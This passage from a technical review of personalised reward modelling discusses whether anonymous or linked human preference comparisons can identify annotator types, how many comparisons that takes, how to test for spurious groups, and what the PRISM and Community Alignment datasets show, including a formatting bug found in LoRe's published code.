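| Pooled DPO | 0.031 / 0.532 | 0.020 / 0.512 | 0.228 / 0.666 |

The binary results match the theory's predictions. The first two personalities are opposites and cancel out, leaving only the third visible, and the pooled model does best on the third and barely better than chance on the others. Adding a third phrase raises EM-DPO's accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for the first personality and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the second, but lowers it from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. Average accuracy rises from 57% to 60%, compared with 75% for training on the true labels.

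The experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem than it first appears. Picking one phrase out of three conveys more information than picking one out of two, so collecting more binary choices might have produced some of the same gain. The theorem also requires trait scores that vary continuously, but the scores in the experiment take only the values −1, 0 and 1. Finally, identifiability assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't guarantee that EM will find the right types in a finite dataset.

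### Correlated tastes

A similar result holds for the correlated probit model, which has no types or known features. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, ICLR 2026) studies this model, in which people's rewards for a set of responses follow a joint normal distribution. The correlations show whether people who like one response tend to like another. Any group with a shared standard would produce such correlations, though a normal distribution cannot represent separate clusters.

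Pairwise choices cannot reveal these correlations. The probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their average rewards divided by the standard deviation of the difference in rewards across people, so a small average difference with little variation can give the same probability as a large one with a lot of variation. Three responses provide three such probabilities, but the model has four unknowns even after fixing the arbitrary zero and scale of the rewards. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, for three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations always fit the same pairwise data.

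Suppose the average rewards for short, medium and long answers are equal. In one population, the three rewards are independent and vary equally. In the other, people who like short answers dislike long ones to the same degree, and vice versa, while everyone is nearly neutral about medium ones. When people compare two lengths, they split 50–50 in both populations. But when they choose among all three, each length wins a third of the time in the first population, while medium answers almost never win in the second.

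Best-of-three choices resolve the ambiguity. The proof combines them with pairwise choices to calculate the share of people who hold each complete ranking. For example, the share who rank A above B and B above C is the share who prefer B to C minus the share who pick B as the best of the three. These shares determine all the averages and correlations.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested this by having a model predict a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. The logit model in the table assigns each item one reward for the whole population, like a pooled Bradley–Terry model. The figures are median accuracies in percent.

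| Data | Logit | Probit, pairs | Probit, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal averages, random correlations | 50 | 51 | 67 |
| Simulated, different averages, random correlations | 63 | 68 | 71 |
| Sushi preferences | 66 | 65 | 68 |
| Joke ratings | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings | 61 | 56 | 61 |

Results on the simulated data with equal averages closely match the theory. On the real data, best-of-three training clearly beats pairwise training for the probit model but improves the simpler logit model by at most two points. The researchers attribute this to strong differences in average popularity, which predict many choices without information about the person. When trained on pairs, the probit model also estimated correlations in simulated data that had none. These estimates varied with the starting values of training, so they aren't evidence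 of groups.

### Why two types are usually recoverable

These negative results seem to conflict with a theorem in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). According to the theorem, anonymous pairwise choices identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models in almost every case, if the data cover every pair from a set of five or more items.

Five items is the threshold because with fewer, there are more unknowns than probabilities. Each of the two types has one reward per item, and one of these can be set to zero, so five items leave four unknown rewards per type. The first type's share of the population is the ninth unknown. Five items form ten pairs, each of which provides one probability. Four items would provide only six probabilities for seven unknowns.

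Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, because the equations are nonlinear. Zhang and colleagues turn them into polynomials and use algebraic geometry to show that almost all parameter values give the same number of solutions as one suitably chosen example. They then solve an example with computer algebra and find exactly two solutions.

The second solution is the first with the names of the types swapped. A model with 30% of people in type 1 and 70% in type 2 makes the same predictions if we swap the two names. This ambiguity, called label switching, is harmless because the groups stay the same, although "type 1" in one training run may correspond to "type 2" in another.

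"Almost every case" means that the model is generically identifiable. The parameter values for which identifiability fails have zero volume among all possible values, just as two lines drawn at random in a plane have zero probability of being parallel and otherwise meet at exactly one point. Strict identifiability allows no exceptions. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), explains that this distinction reconciles the theorem with an explicit counterexample from 2019, which showed that Bradley–Terry mixtures are not strictly identifiable.

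Full rankings, too, can make a mixture generically but not strictly identifiable. According to Fang and colleagues, a mixture of Plackett–Luce models over ten items is not strictly identifiable with six or more types, but it is generically identifiable with up to 24.

Opposite types are one of the exceptions. With five items, two types are opposites only if all four of the second type's rewards equal the first type's multiplied by −1, which would almost never happen if both types were drawn at random. The theorem also covers only two types, whereas the counterexamples allow any distribution of tastes, and a continuous spread of tastes will often include people on opposite sides.

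How useful the theorem is depends on the data. Annotators usually share some standards, such as a dislike of nonsense, which keeps their types from being opposites. But removing the pairs on which everyone agrees, as Poddar and colleagues did for UF-P-2, also removes the evidence of those shared standards. VPL had identifiers to separate the two simulated annotators, but in anonymous data with equal numbers of each, annotators would split evenly on every pair. Populations close to this exception are technically identifiable, but separating them from other populations would take a lot of data because their choice probabilities are so similar.

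Many preference datasets also contain only two responses to each prompt, so they lack the ten comparisons among five responses that the theorem needs. A model could connect different prompts through shared features, as Chidambaram and colleagues do, but the theorem is about unrelated items and would no longer apply directly. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) studies mixtures with features, using rankings of each person's top choices. It similarly shows that these mixtures are never strictly identifiable with two or more types, but that with two types they are generically identifiable if the features meet a further condition.

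### Linking one person's choices

Linking each annotator's choices with an identifier removes much of the problem without a third response. Suppose half the annotators have a reward vector b and half have −b. Everyone judges two pairs with the same feature difference, and in each pair an annotator picks the response their group favors with probability 0.9. A person's two choices then point in the same direction 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% for people who choose at random.

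Chidambaram and colleagues state that no finite number of binary choices per person is enough, but their counterexample covers only one choice per person. The derivative argument of Bajari and colleagues suggests that two choices from the same person are enough. Single binary choices reveal the averages of odd powers of people's tastes. The rate at which a person's two choices agree, across many combinations of pairs, reveals the averages of even powers, including squares. With unlimited annotators and the same conditions on features and tastes as before, these averages would determine the whole distribution of tastes.

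Knowing the distribution of tastes is different from knowing one person's taste, which takes many more choices. Chidambaram and colleagues show when binary choices suffice for that. The Bradley–Terry formula can be rearranged so that

b·d = log [ P / (1 − P) ]

where P is the person's probability of preferring the first response in a pair with feature difference d. Each pair gives one linear equation for the reward vector b. If the pairs vary in as many independent directions as there are features, the equations have exactly one solution.

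LoRe's reward functions use 4,096 numbers for each response. Solving for an unrestricted reward vector of that length would take at least 4,096 suitably varied comparisons from one person, even if we knew the exact probability that the person would prefer one response to the other in each comparison. A single choice shows only which response the person picked, not that probability. Methods that use a few types, or a few weights per person, avoid this requirement.

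More comparisons help only if they distinguish between possible explanations of people's choices. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a manufacturer models how income affects people's choice between two cars, one more expensive and more fuel-efficient than the other. One set of parameters implies that richer people like high prices less and efficiency more. Another implies that richer people are drawn to high prices and that efficiency doesn't matter. Both predict the same choices, so asking more people about the same two cars would never separate them, but adding a third car that is expensive and inefficient would.

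## How many annotators and comparisons does it take?

Even when types are identifiable in principle, a dataset may be too small to reveal them. The number of comparisons per annotator determines how reliably an algorithm can assign each person to a type. The number of annotators in a type determines how well its reward model will fit other people of that type. Extra annotators often cannot make up for too few comparisons from each, or the reverse. Each additional type leaves fewer people per type and adds another reward model to learn.

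### Placing one annotator

Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator and a developer already knows both reward functions. The types choose alike on 80% of pairs. On the other 20%, the distinguishing pairs, type 1 annotators pick the first response with probability 0.7 and type 2 annotators pick it with probability 0.3.

Someone who makes 15 comparisons will see about three distinguishing pairs, and the other twelve provide no evidence about the person's type. The best rule is to assign the type that matches most of the person's choices on those three pairs. This rule is wrong when at least two of the three choices go against the person's type, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

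| Comparisons | Distinguishing pairs (average) | Annotators misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 22% |
| 45 | 9 | 9.9% |
| 75 | 15 | 5.0% |
| 125 | 25 | 1.7% |
| 225 | 45 | 0.2% |

The table assumes that every annotator sees exactly the average number of distinguishing pairs. In a random draw the number varies, and about 4% of annotators with 15 comparisons see none. This variation raises the first error rate in the table to about 25% and the last to about 0.3%.

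Each additional distinguishing pair multiplies the error by roughly 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.92. This factor depends heavily on how much the types differ. If the two types picked the first response with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the factor would be 0.98, and the same reliability would take about four times as many comparisons. These are best-case figures, since a real algorithm also has to learn the reward functions from the same choices.

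### A 5% minority in a panel of 200

Now suppose type 2 makes up 5% of the population, so a panel of 200 includes about ten type 2 annotators. With 15 comparisons each, a rule that treats the types as equally common, as MaxMin-RLHF does, correctly places about eight of the ten. But it also puts 22% of the 190 majority annotators, or 41 people, in the supposed minority cluster, which then has 49 members. On new distinguishing pairs, this cluster would choose the majority's favourite 64% of the time.

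Using the true group shares doesn't help. If an annotator makes all three choices in the minority's direction, the odds that they belong to the minority (type 2) are multiplied by (7/3)³, or 12.7. But those odds start at 5 to 95, so the posterior probability reaches only 0.40. The algorithm therefore assigns everyone to the majority, which is correct for 95% of annotators but misses every member of the minority.

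With 225 comparisons each, the same rule finds nearly all ten minority annotators and usually misplaces nobody from the majority. The developer then has to learn the minority's reward model from ten people. If each judges a given pair once, the estimated probability of picking the first response has a standard error of √(0.21/10), or 0.145, so an estimate of 0.3 is hard to distinguish from 0.5. If all members of a type share one reward function, as the model assumes, more comparisons from these ten would solve the problem. But real members probably differ a little, in which case more comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of these ten people's preferences.

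Chance also affects how many minority members join the panel. About 6% of random panels of 200 would include five or fewer. Recruiting 100 minority members at random would take about 2,000 annotators, or 450,000 comparisons at 225 per annotator.

### Sufficient and necessary sizes

Theorems about sample size give either a sufficient size or a necessary one. A sufficient size guarantees that a method succeeds for every population that meets the theorem's assumptions, although far less data may be enough in practice. With less data than a necessary size, every method in the class considered will fail for at least one such population, so only a necessary size can show that a dataset is too small.

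Saravanan and colleagues give sufficient sizes for deciding whether to average out disagreement on a question, personalise, or ask for more information. Their rule compares the lasting disagreement τ and the no-preference share α with thresholds. The required number of repeat pairs, in which one person answers the same question twice, is

(32 / Γ²) × log(6Q / δ)

Γ is the margin, the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold. Q is the number of questions, and δ is the allowed probability of any wrong decision. For a margin of 0.1, one question and a 5% error, the theorem requires about 15,300 repeat pairs, about 61,300 single choices and about 960 choices with the option to abstain. Halving the margin quadruples all three numbers. Increasing the number of questions from one to 1,000 multiplies the requirement per question by only 2.4, because Q is inside the logarithm.

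Much less data would usually be enough. A normal approximation suggests that around 400 repeat pairs would measure τ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, if the overall split is known precisely. In the simulation by Saravanan and colleagues, the rule worked with at most 64 repeat pairs per question and a margin of 0.13, for which the formula would require over 9,000 pairs.

For latent types, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse a mixture of K equally large Bradley–Terry types. There are n annotators and m responses, and each annotator compares a random selection of pairs. The algorithm first counts each response's wins minus its losses for every annotator. With 200 responses, this summarises a person's choices in 200 numbers instead of 19,900, one for each possible pair. It preserves most of the distance between types while cutting the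 noise by a factor of about √m. The algorithm then clusters the summaries and fits a reward to each response within each cluster. It needs at most on the order of

K × max(m, n) × log m × (log n)²

comparisons per type. The number of responses appears because each one has a reward to learn, and the number of annotators because each one needs placing. More types require more comparisons in each, since the clusters are harder to separate. For comparison, the necessary size is on the order of m comparisons per type, even if somebody reveals who belongs to which type, and at least one comparison from each annotator.

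The formula shows how the required number of comparisons grows, but it is a poor guide to how many to collect. The theorem's explicit version includes a factor of 512. For 200 responses and 200 annotators split evenly into two types, it requires about 15 million comparisons per type, but the 100 annotators in each type would provide only 2 million if they each judged every possible pair once. Even with 15 million, the theorem would allow 19% of each type to be assigned to the wrong group.

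A second theorem by Wu and colleagues, which matters more for small groups, bounds the error in a type's rewards by a constant times the larger of two terms. The first is a noise term that shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The second is the number of annotators wrongly added to or left out of the type, divided by the type's true size. In the 5% example with 15 comparisons and equal assumed shares, the estimated minority wrongly includes 41 people and omits two, so this ratio is 43/10. The theorem then gives no guarantee about the minority's reward model, no matter how many further comparisons the developer collects for fitting it.

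Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove a guarantee closer to chatbot training. They learn a set of F features shared by all annotators, then sort people into K types by hard assignment. The guarantee covers how far the resulting policies fall short of the best reward for each person. With M comparisons per annotator, the average shortfall is at most on the order of

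(F × K / M + mismatch²)^(1/4)

leaving out logarithms and the error from learning the features. The mismatch measures how much annotators' choices differ from those of the cluster they join. Adding types reduces it, but increases the first term because each model becomes harder to learn. Doubling the number of types requires twice as many comparisons per annotator to keep the first term constant. The power of ¼ makes progress slow, since halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many comparisons even when the mismatch is zero.

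Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound for personalised models, on the order of √(F / M). Under this bound, halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. They attribute the slower rate for clusters mainly to their proof, which must cover every possible assignment of people to clusters, so the rate may not reflect how clustering performs. The guarantee also concerns reward rather than cluster assignment, so the policies could do well even if many people were in the wrong cluster.

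The sample size needed can grow much faster with the number of types, K, when the data are anonymous. *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (2018) studies types that each have a reference ranking, from which people's rankings deviate at random. The sample size it gives as sufficient includes powers of 1 divided by the smallest type's share, with exponents that grow with K². According to *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (2020), the sample size for such mixtures grows only logarithmically with the number of items, but the data must contain groups of comparisons from the same ranking.

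Other guarantees depend explicitly on the gap between types. *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that serves one random user at a time and asks for one comparison. Each user has a reward vector, and vectors from different types are at least γ apart. The number of rounds sufficient to cluster everyone correctly grows in proportion to the number of users and to 1/γ², so halving γ raises that number about fourfold. The guarantee doesn't apply if tastes vary continuously, because then there is no gap.

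Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, use a fixed dataset and don't need to know the number of types. One version of their method groups only annotators who have made a minimum number of comparisons. For 200 annotators and a 5% error, the formula requires at least 800 comparisons per person with two features and 27,600 with ten, even when the data cover the features as evenly as possible. Their experiments needed fewer. On human comparisons of Reddit summaries, the main version came close to the best achievable reward with about 400 comparisons per person. That best reward was estimated from the full dataset, so the test measures how well a small sample reproduces a larger one.

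*Preference Completion* (2015) studies a continuous model that, like LoRe, assumes the table of everyone's rewards has low rank. For rank r, d₁ users and d₂ items, about r × (1 + d₂/d₁) comparisons per user are necessary and sufficient, ignoring logarithmic factors. With rank 5 and as many users as items, that is about ten comparisons per user, although the logarithmic factors could make the sufficient number many times larger.

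For the correlated probit model, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that estimating every average reward and covariance to within ε takes on the order of n²/ε² best-of-three choices, where n is the number of responses. Their upper and lower bounds match apart from logarithms and a factor for rare rankings. The n² arises because every pair of responses has its own covariance. With 100 responses, average variances of 1 and a 5% failure rate, the lower bound implies that estimating every covariance to within 0.0125 takes at least 495,000 choices. The upper bound is too large to be a practical guide because it includes the probability of the rarest ranking of any three responses, raised to the power of −24. Three responses have six rankings, so that probability is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 6²⁴, or about 5 × 10¹⁸.

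Learning the population's average reward takes far fewer comparisons per person than finding types, but Shirali and colleagues proved that it can't be learned from single choices. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many times the same person must repeat a comparison on the same task to rank chatbots by average reward. If the smallest difference between two chatbots' averages is Δ, on the order of log(1/Δ) repetitions are necessary and sufficient. A standard method that estimates each person's rewards and then averages them needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions, because the individual estimates are biased and averaging over more people doesn't remove the bias.

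Their correction relies on a series for the reward difference of someone who picks A with probability p:

log [ p / (1 − p) ] = Σ_k [ p^k − (1 − p)^k ] / k

With d repeats, a simple function of the number of wins equals the first d terms on average. For p = 0.7, the true difference is 0.85, and the average estimate is 0.40 with one choice, 0.71 with three and 0.80 with five. Some platforms don't collect even this many repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from the chatbot-comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and few of those would be repeats.

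### Choosing the number of types

The theorems of Wu and colleagues and Park and colleagues take K as given. Researchers usually choose it by comparing fits with different values.

Held-out likelihood is the most direct method. It leaves out some of each annotator's choices, infers the person's type from the rest, and measures the probability the model assigns to the missing choices. Another version leaves out whole annotators, which also tests whether the types describe new people. Likelihood is more informative here than accuracy. In the 5% example, placing all ten minority members correctly would change the predictions on 1% of comparisons (5% of people on 20% of pairs) and raise accuracy on those from 30% to 70%. Overall accuracy would rise by 0.4 percentage points, which most evaluations could not detect.

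Information criteria use all the data for fitting and subtract a penalty for each extra parameter. In units of log-likelihood, the Akaike criterion (AIC) subtracts 1 per parameter and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) subtracts half the logarithm of the sample size. Suppose each reward function has ten weights. A second type then adds 11 parameters, which are its ten weights and its share of the annotators. With 200 annotators as the sample size, adding the type must raise the log-likelihood by more than 11 to improve the AIC score and by more than 29 to improve the BIC score. With 15 comparisons per annotator, the log-likelihood of the true two-type model is only about 0.4 higher than that of a pooled model on average. With 225, it is about 104 higher. Both criteria would therefore tend to miss the minority with 15 comparisons per annotator and find it with 225.

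The usual derivations of these criteria don't hold for mixtures, because a type with a share of zero can have any reward function without affecting the fit. The criteria also make little sense for language models with billions of parameters, so held-out likelihood is safer for those models.

To test whether the groups are stable, researchers repeatedly draw a new panel from the original annotators with replacement and refit the model. Group labels may change between runs, so researchers check which pairs of annotators land in the same group each time. The adjusted Rand index measures this agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings. A real but rare group can fail the test because a resampled panel contains, on average, only about six of every ten of its members, some more than once. Stability also doesn't prove that the groups are separate, because the model may split annotators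 near the middle in every run even if they vary evenly along one strong dimension.

Some methods replace K with a rule for when two people count as different, but the groups they find still depend on the amount of data. Wang and colleagues' algorithm starts with all users linked and cuts a link when two people's estimated reward vectors differ by more than their combined uncertainty. Liu and colleagues' algorithm starts with no links and adds one only if the two vectors are close enough after allowing for uncertainty. With very few comparisons, the first algorithm puts everyone in one group, while the second puts each person in a separate group.

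### Testing for groups that do not exist

Clustering algorithms such as K-means divide any dataset into the requested number of clusters, even when one would be enough. The earlier coin-flip example showed that hard assignment can split identical annotators into two apparently different types. Soft EM is less prone to this, but in a finite sample it usually still fits slightly different reward functions to the noise. A plot of the clusters or a difference in their average choices is therefore not evidence of real groups, because the algorithm chose the clusters to be different.

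A simulated-null test measures how much apparent structure an undivided population would produce:

1. Fit a pooled model to the real choices.
2. Use its probabilities to simulate new choices, keeping the same annotators and the same pairs.
3. Run the whole procedure on the simulated data, including the choice of K and all random starts, and record how much the types improve the fit over a pooled model.
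4. Repeat this many times and compare the results with the improvement on the real data.

If 9 of 999 simulations show at least as much improvement as the real data, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.01. Retraining a language model 1,000 times would take too much compute, but researchers could run the test with simple reward functions on fixed embeddings.

A permutation test does not rely on the pooled model's probabilities. For each pair of responses, it shuffles the choices among the annotators who judged that pair. This preserves how the choices split on each pair and how many comparisons each annotator made, but it breaks any connection between one annotator's choices on different pairs. The test works only if several annotators judged the same pair.

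Such a test can detect groups with far fewer comparisons per person than an algorithm needs to place individuals. Suppose there are 200 annotators, half of each type, with three distinguishing choices each. A person makes all three choices in the same direction with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37, so about 74 people do so. After shuffling, the expected number is 50, with a standard deviation of about 6. The real count is about four standard deviations higher, so the test would clearly detect the groups, even though the algorithm misplaces 22% of annotators.

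With a 5% minority, the expected number is again 74, but shuffling now gives about 69, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance. A null result in a dataset of this size is therefore no evidence that all annotators share one standard.

A significant result doesn't prove that there are discrete types either. A person's choices can also be correlated because tastes vary continuously or because the person tends to pick the response on the left. To test for discrete types, researchers can simulate data from a model in which reward vectors follow a single bell curve, with the average and spread estimated from the real data. Types are a better explanation only if adding them to the model improves the fit more on the real data than on the simulated data.

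### Choosing the questions

In the example, 80% of comparisons don't help identify an annotator's type. If the developer asks only about pairs that distinguish the types, 45 questions are as informative as 225 unselected ones, and with 15 questions the developer misplaces 5% of annotators instead of 22%. Pairs on which the types disagree more sharply reduce the error further. If the types pick the first response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the developer would misplace 2.8% of annotators after three questions.

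The developer can also stop questioning an annotator once the answers are clear enough. If the types are equally common and questioning ends when one type leads by four choices, the error is 1 / (1 + (7/3)⁴), or 3.3%, and the average annotator answers 9.3 questions. Asking everyone the same number of questions takes 19 each to reach that error, or about 95 if the pairs are random. For a type that makes up 5% of annotators, a lead of four raises the posterior probability to only 0.61, and reaching 0.95 requires a lead of seven.

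Liu and colleagues' algorithm combines a person's choices with those of similar annotators, then selects the comparison whose features the existing data cover least, without reference to types. If the data cover every feature well except one, each selected comparison can help as much as d ordinary ones, where d is the number of features. This assumes that the algorithm can present a pair with any desired difference in features, which is hard to arrange with written responses.

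The test of the method started with 20% of the data and added 500 chosen comparisons for one person. The remaining shortfall in reward was 57.5% smaller than with 500 random comparisons on the Reddit summaries, and 18.0% smaller on simulated data. The existing data also helped, since the shortfall was 87.6% smaller on the Reddit data and 58.7% smaller in simulation than with a method that chose its comparisons actively but started with no data.

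Active questioning needs a pilot study, because the developer must learn something about the types' reward functions before knowing which pairs distinguish them. A pilot with few minority members may miss the pairs on which they differ from the majority, and later questions would then concentrate on divisions within the majority. Better questions reduce the number of comparisons needed to screen each person for a rare type, but the quality of a reward model for that type still depends on how many of its members the developer recruits.

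## Do real preference datasets contain recoverable groups?

Two public datasets of chatbot preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment, include participants from several countries and the annotator identifiers needed to look for latent types. On these datasets, models of individual people have predicted choices at most a few percentage points better than pooled models, and often no better. This is evidence against large groups with sharply opposed standards, but it is much weaker evidence against small groups or subtle differences.

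### Who took part and what they compared

PRISM's 1,500 participants talked to chatbots about values and controversial topics. According to Ryan and colleagues, each person started five or six conversations with various language models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. Researchers turn these scores into choices by comparing every pair of responses to the same message. Four responses give six pairs, but these come from only four scores, so they carry less information than six separate comparisons. After filtering the data for their tests, Ryan and colleagues were left with 723 people with a median of 22 pairs each.

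Community Alignment is larger, with 233,319 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Some annotators made hundreds of choices, and 941 people in the English-language data have at least 100 usable comparisons.

The datasets also differ in the responses they offer. PRISM's came from 21 language models, each responding independently. Zhang and colleagues found that responses sampled this way tend to express the same outlook. Among sets of four responses to everyday prompts, only 15% included a response with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised economic and physical security. For Community Alignment, they instead asked for sets of responses written together to represent diverse values. In their tests, this method raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. A religious and a secular annotator might disagree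 about how to console someone who is grieving, but we can't see this in their choices if every response is secular. PRISM's data could therefore fail to show a real division among its participants.

When people in the separate survey chose among responses with different values, their average scores formed a single cluster centred on balanced responses. Some of the spread is due to chance, because each person saw about seven prompts on each of the two main value dimensions. Even if everyone had picked at random among the two opposed responses and the balanced one, the averages would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

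### Why simulated groups cannot answer the question

Most of the successful tests of EM, VPL and related methods used simulated annotators. Koo and colleagues used choices by real people, but created the groups themselves.

Recovering simulated groups shows that a method can detect groups, but not that real preference datasets contain them. Simulated groups still help researchers interpret a failure, because finding no groups in real data means little unless the same method can find groups planted in similar data.

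### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues ran both kinds of test. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), is the model with signed weights that they compared with LoRe on simulated annotators. It splits each person's weights into a part that everyone shares, w̄, and a personal part, δ_i:

r_i(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_i)

As in LoRe, e(x, y) is a 4,096-dimensional embedding from a frozen reward model, and V contains the basis directions. Training fits V, w̄ and every δ_i jointly, with separate penalties on the size of the shared and personal rewards. Setting every δ_i to zero after training gives everyone the same reward function, and the resulting change in held-out accuracy shows how much the personal rewards contributed.

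The Community Alignment experiment used 200 annotators who had made a median of 225 comparisons in English. RBD predicted about 67% of held-out choices, three percentage points more than the original reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the improvement came from the shared part. The result was the same without the penalty on personal rewards, so the penalty didn't cause it. The personal part also didn't help for the 141 annotators with at least 200 comparisons, or for the 37 with at least 250.

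The researchers also tried adapting the model to new people. They fitted the shared part to 140 annotators, froze it, and fitted a personal part for each of 60 others. The table gives held-out accuracy in percent.

| Choices from each new person | Shared part only | With personal part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 |

Personalising never helped, and with five or ten choices it appears to have fitted noise.

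Another test scored each person's held-out choices with that person's own reward function and with a randomly chosen other person's. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, the average difference was about zero. For 60 simulated people with planted preferences who all judged the same pool of responses, a person's own function scored 40 percentage points higher than another person's.

PRISM has far fewer choices per person than the simulation, so Eldagla and colleagues also added an artificial signal to PRISM. They replaced any existing preference along one direction of the embeddings with a new one, in which two groups of people preferred opposite ends. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. RBD can therefore find two opposed groups in a dataset of PRISM's size, at least when the signal is strong.

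The planted signal was very strong. Even at the weaker of the two reported strengths, it was half as large as the typical difference between two responses, measured across all 4,096 numbers. A real difference in values between annotator groups might be much weaker.

### What the negative result leaves open

These tests could easily miss small groups. In the earlier example of a 5% minority, placing every member correctly raised overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. RBD's estimate of the personal contribution varied by about 0.2 points between runs, so a gain that small would be hard to detect.

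Swapping reward functions between people is an even weaker test for small groups. If 95% of annotators share one standard and 5% share another, two randomly chosen people have the same standard about 90% of the time, in which case swapping their reward functions changes nothing. The simulated people each had a different standard, which made their differences as easy to detect as possible.

The embeddings also limit which groups RBD can recover. Eldagla and colleagues used one frozen reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and RBD can only take weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers in its embeddings. A reward model trained to predict a single standard may have discarded the features on which people differ. A different model, or one with embeddings retrained on these people's choices, might capture divisions that RBD cannot represent.

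The more detailed checks cover only English-language annotators in Community Alignment, so they can't rule out groups divided by language. The PRISM test had a median of 15 held-out pairs per person. Eldagla and colleagues conclude only that RBD could not recover personal preferences from these data, not that people have none.

### The error in LoRe's results

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted people's choices more accurately than earlier methods, even for new people. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the published code, they found that it stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list. Rejected responses therefore reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, and the model could identify them from the punctuation alone. The held-out data had the same flaw, so testing on it did not expose the problem.

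Formatting both responses the same way reduced held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. The LoRe team indicated in private correspondence that the bug had affected their published figures. In the later comparison on Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of held-out ones, so it had largely memorised its training data.

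An accuracy of 98% should also have seemed implausibly high, because people are less consistent than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. Suppose a person gives their usual answer with probability p, independently each time, and never calls the responses equal. The two answers then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which gives a p of about 0.85 for strong preferences and 0.71 for slight ones. Even a perfect model of these people could not predict their choices more accurately than that. Ten people are a small sample, and the study let them call two responses about the same, so the true limits may be somewhat different.

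### Studies that report gains

Other researchers do report that personalisation helps on real users. Much of the disagreement comes from what they compare it with.

Ryan and colleagues tested several methods on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots. They kept only people with at least five pairs, prompts that seemed suited to personalisation, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. Their own method, SynthesizeMe, writes a description of a person from their past choices, then gives a language model that description and some of the choices.

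*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used PRISM. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, represents each person's preferences as a weighted sum of shared reward functions, as LoRe does, but trains the starting weights so that they adapt well to a few of that person's choices. The table shows percent accuracy on PRISM. The middle column is from Ryan and colleagues, using Llama-3.1-8B, and the last is from Cai and colleagues.

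| Model | Pooled model had more training data | Models had the same training data |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64.3 | 64.4 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 64.3 |
| PAL | 54.2 | 61.5 |
| LoRe | – | 63.0 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 63.1 | 64.4 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | – | 64.9 |

In the study by Ryan and colleagues, VPL is six points behind the pooled model and PAL is ten points behind. But the pooled model and the fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe trained on the unfiltered data, while VPL and PAL trained on a smaller, filtered set. When Cai and colleagues gave the models the same data, VPL matched the pooled model and PAL closed most of the gap. The two studies used different test sets, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but the large deficits probably reflect the smaller training set more than any harm from personalisation. Even with equal data, none of VPL, PAL and LoRe beat the pooled model.

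SynthesizeMe's clearest gains were over a baseline weaker than the pooled model. On PRISM, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly predicted 54.4% of choices from the prompt and responses alone, and 57.8% when it was also given some of the person's earlier choices. The pooled model reached 63.5%. Without those earlier choices, the Llama model had no examples from PRISM, so they may have helped by showing what PRISM participants generally like. Giving the model another person's choices would test this.

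There is some evidence that the descriptions were specific to each person. PRISM participants stated at the start what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini classified the 70-billion-parameter model's descriptions as matching the right person's statement 56% of the time, and a random person's statement about 46% of the time. But participants chose their own topics, so a description could match because it reflects someone's interests rather than their standard for judging responses.

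Meta Reward Modeling gained half a point over the pooled model on PRISM. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, with 150 training choices from each annotator, it gained 1.2 points (69.3% compared with 68.1%). More choices per person may help, although the gain is still small. The gain could also come from better shared reward functions, as RBD's did. Testing the shared starting weights without adaptation would separate the two explanations. Two reward functions did slightly better than one, and adding more made no noticeable difference, so there is little sign of many distinct types.

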